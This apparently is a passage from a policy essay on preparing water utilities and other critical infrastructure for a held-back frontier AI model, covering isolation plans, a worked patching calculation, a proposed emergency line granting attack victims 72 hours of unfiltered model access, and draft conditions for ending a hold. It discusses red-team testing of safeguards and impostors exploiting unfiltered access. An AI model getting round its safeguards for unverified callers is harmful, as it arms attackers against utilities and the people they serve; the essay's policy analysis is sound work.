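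Disconnecting a water plant protects the supply only if the plant can keep running. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme to prepare operators to run in isolation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency wants them to be able to do so safely "for weeks to months". It also wants them to assume that in a conflict their internet connections and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks.

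Few plants seem ready. In another SANS survey, of 696 people who work with industrial systems, only 15% said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central controls, and 40% did not know. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) contrasts these answers with those of security chiefs, all of whom expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network. The chiefs were asked an easier question, because a plant that loses its office network may still have its central controls. But only 14% of them reported routine technical tests, so I would not put much weight on their confidence.

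Tests probably help with recovery too. Among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and built them fully into their continuity planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are self-assessments, and well-funded organisations are likely both to test more and to recover faster. According to Eurasia Review, a restarted controller may still be under an attacker's control, so staff must check its passwords, its settings and the physical process before trusting it again.

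A small water utility could disconnect the plant for an afternoon, with the contractor present, and write down everything that stops working. It should also teach a second person to run the pumps by hand. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

When patches are available, the utility should install them in stages. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large operators, recommended careful testing and staged rollouts after the November outages, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. If a plant has six equal pumps and updates one first, a bad update disables only a sixth of its pumping capacity.

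### A utility with 120 devices

Suppose a utility has 120 control devices that all need a repair, and it can safely repair 15 in each monthly maintenance window, so the work will take eight months. Outsiders can reach 20 of the devices through the internet or the contractor's connection. The table compares repairing the devices in random order, repairing those 20 first, and isolating those 20 in the first week before repairing the other 100.

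| Days from the start | Devices repaired under any plan | Repaired or isolated, if the 20 are isolated first | Flawed and reachable: random order | Flawed and reachable: most exposed first | Flawed and reachable: isolation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 17.5 on average | 5 | 0 |
| 90 | 45 | 65 | 12.5 on average | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 90 | 110 | 5 on average | 0 | 0 |
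| 240 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of repairs is the same under every plan, but the danger is not. One way to measure it is to add up the days that each reachable device stays flawed. With repairs in random order at the end of each month, the total is

30 × (20 + 17.5 + 15 + 12.5 + 10 + 7.5 + 5 + 2.5) = 2,700 device-days.

Repairing the most exposed devices first reduces the total to 30 × (20 + 5) = 750. Isolating them within a week, before the utility has installed any patches, reduces it to 20 × 7 = 140, about 5% of the first total.

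The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of isolation. An attacker who gets into the office network might reach the other 100 devices from there, and the contractor might quietly restore the old connection because it was convenient. Fixing new flaws will also take up maintenance windows. If these fixes take five of the 15 places each month, the first round of repairs will last 12 months instead of eight, and if they take all 15, it will never finish.

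Spending more money can shorten the work only up to a point. To finish in 90 days, the utility would have to repair 40 devices in each window. It could hire more technicians to do this, but it would also have to run much more of the plant by hand at once.

### What governments have to settle

Operators already have plenty of official advice. The US agency NIST published the latest final edition of its guide to operational technology in September 2023. It began a revision in January 2026, announced in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), and comments on a September draft were due by 30 November. In October the NSA published advice on treating every network as though attackers may already be inside. The NSA acknowledged that old equipment may not support the usual controls, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

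One technician cannot do all this, so governments need to say which tasks come first. WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, offers a model. Its *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* reduces the isolation guide to four tasks: mapping every connection, removing dependencies on office systems, building and testing a graduated plan, and keeping a paper copy.

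Governments also have to pay, because many small operators can't. The August signatories want public money to go first to essential services that lack staff or budget. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, called in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* for resilience to become a central objective of American AI security policy. It also wants CISA to set mandatory minimum standards for control equipment in federal buildings. Private utilities would not have to follow them, but suppliers that sell to both utilities and the federal government might build safer products.

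CI Fortify is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that the guidance could be used against operators in later lawsuits, insurance disputes or regulatory examinations. A utility could therefore face a claim if it ignores the guidance and suffers an attack, and perhaps another if it disconnects its systems and interrupts the supply. A law could protect operators that follow a tested plan in good faith, without protecting those that ignore a specific warning. Eurasia Review suggests that large operators decide beforehand who may order emergency restrictions. This would make such a law easier to apply, because a court could check whether the right person made the decision.

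### An emergency line for victims

An organisation under attack can't wait for the next maintenance window. In Mint, two Yale law students propose an American emergency line for AI cyberdefence. A victim would get monitored access to leading models without their usual filters for a limited time, such as 72 hours.

Their main example is OpenCode, which makes a coding tool and came under attack for 48 hours in October 2026. The company used frontier models to defend itself until the models' filters began blocking its requests. It had already applied to an OpenAI programme that gives defenders fewer restrictions, and by coincidence OpenAI accepted it during the attack.

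CISA would check that callers were genuine. Nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations have enrolled in its free scanning service, so it already knows who they are. It has also warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that attackers were targeting them. The students add that lying to a federal agency is a crime, which should deter impostors.

That threat will not deter a gang abroad. Enrolment also confirms only that a hospital exists, so an intruder who controlled the hospital's email could ask for help in its name. CISA could reduce the risk by calling back on a number registered in advance and asking a second employee to confirm the request. The developer could also restrict the model to the victim's own systems.

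The 4,300 warnings average roughly 90 a month, or three a day. If every warning led to a call and one caller in 100 was an impostor, about 11 impostors a year would get three days with an unfiltered model. They would gain most during a hold on general release, when the gap between the held model and what attackers can already use is widest. A mass attack could also overwhelm the line. The PaperCut campaign hit 395 organisations, and if each one called, the line would receive more than four months' worth of calls at once.

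The line would suit a software company like OpenCode better than a water utility, whose technician may not know how to supervise AI agents. The utility should be able to nominate a security firm to use the access on its behalf. If the utility has followed the official advice and disconnected its plant, the model cannot reach the controllers, so someone has to bring records out for it to examine. The 72 hours may be enough to stop an attack but not to rebuild what it destroyed. The proposal is still worth a trial with organisations that register in advance, since OpenCode got help in time only because it had applied before it needed any.

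### Draft conditions for ending a hold

If a government or developer holds back a model so that operators can prepare, someone has to decide when the operators have done enough. The conditions below are a first draft. The hold would end once the first four were met, or when the time limit ran out.

| Condition | What certifiers measure | Threshold | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Confirmed serious flaws that the developer found with the model | A repair or tested workaround for 90% | The government's clearinghouse for flaws |
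| Exposure | Operators with no known-flawed control device that strangers can reach | 90% of large operators, 75% of small ones | Licensed auditors |
| Manual operation | Operators that have run for 48 hours while disconnected | 50% | Licensed auditors |
| Misuse | Outside testers' attempts to get around the public version's safeguards | No complete attack on a simulated utility in 200 hours of attempts | Government testers |
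| Time limit | Days since the hold began | 120, unless a court finds a specific remaining danger | A court |

Two of these conditions would not work as written. Maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the open-source flaws from Project Glasswing after almost seven months, so requiring 90% to be repaired within 120 days is unrealistic. That requirement also gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly, because repairing 90% of ten flaws is easier than repairing 90% of 10,000. A better version would name the software that essential services depend on most, require the developer to search all of it, and count only flaws that would let an attacker take control.

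The manual-operation condition is also too strict. If only 15% of plants can run by hand for more than 48 hours, that share will not rise to half in four months. A more realistic test is whether half of plants have disconnected their vital systems for a few hours and dealt with whatever stopped working.

The exposure condition is much more practical because it does not depend on patches. The utility with 120 devices could meet it in a week by isolating devices, or in two months by repairing the most exposed ones first. If the condition instead required repairs to 90% of its devices, the utility would need eight months, because after seven it would have repaired only 105 of the required 108. By then an open-weight model might have caught up, since estimates of the lag range from four to seven months.

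### Who certifies, and how many operators are enough

Developers want to release their models and operators want to look competent, so neither should certify the results. Auditors could scan for exposed devices from outside and visit a random sample of plants without warning. A sample of a few hundred can be enough. If 280 of 300 large operators pass, the share of all large operators that would pass is probably above 90%, because if it were exactly 90%, a result that good would occur only about 3% of the time. A common fund should pay the auditors, so that no company can choose a lenient one.

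How large a share must be hardened depends on whether the rule counts operators or the people they serve. Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities, and the 100 largest serve 80% of the population. A rule that required hardening utilities that serve 90% of the population could leave about 450 small utilities exposed. The draft's separate thresholds for large and small utilities would leave up to 225 small ones and ten large ones exposed.

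The 235 utilities still exposed would be enough for attackers to find a victim. Suppose each exposed utility has a 1% chance of a successful attack in a given month. With all 1,000 exposed, attackers would succeed ten times a month on average. With 235 exposed, they would succeed two or three times, and the chance of at least one success that month would still be 91%. In the SANS survey, 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed devices, so a small plant cannot count on being overlooked. Meeting the threshold should therefore reduce the damage, but a government could not truthfully promise that there would be no attacks after the hold.

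Thresholds like these prevent one slow operator from blocking everyone, but a slow supplier still could. If one contractor controls the pumps at 300 of the 900 small utilities and refuses to secure its connection, a third of the utilities fail and the hold continues. Certifiers could count a utility as safe if it disconnected the contractor and could run without the contractor's help. For those that can't, the time limit is the last resort. Certifiers should publish the number of utilities that fail but not their names, which would give attackers a list of targets.

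The developer has the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose a hold costs it $100 million a month. Giving each of the 1,000 utilities $50,000 to disconnect exposed equipment would cost $50 million, so the developer would save money if this ended the hold a month sooner. The money would go to the places that need it most. But the developer would also be tempted to pay for certificates instead of protection, which is another reason for surprise visits.

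### If a rival releases first

A rival's release is a reason to end the hold only if attackers can use the rival's model as effectively as the one on hold. Government testers should run the same attack and misuse tests on both models. The hold still protects people if the rival's safeguards work. If those safeguards are weak, or the rival has published the weights, continuing the hold mainly denies defenders a useful tool, so the developer should release its model with its own safeguards on while operators keep working towards the other conditions.

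This exception would reward the least careful company, which would get the first customers and end its competitor's hold. A national law could prevent that by applying the same conditions to every frontier developer that sells in the country. The law could keep a foreign company's product off the local market, but it could not stop criminals from downloading the model's weights. The 120-day limit allows for this, since it matches the shorter estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up.
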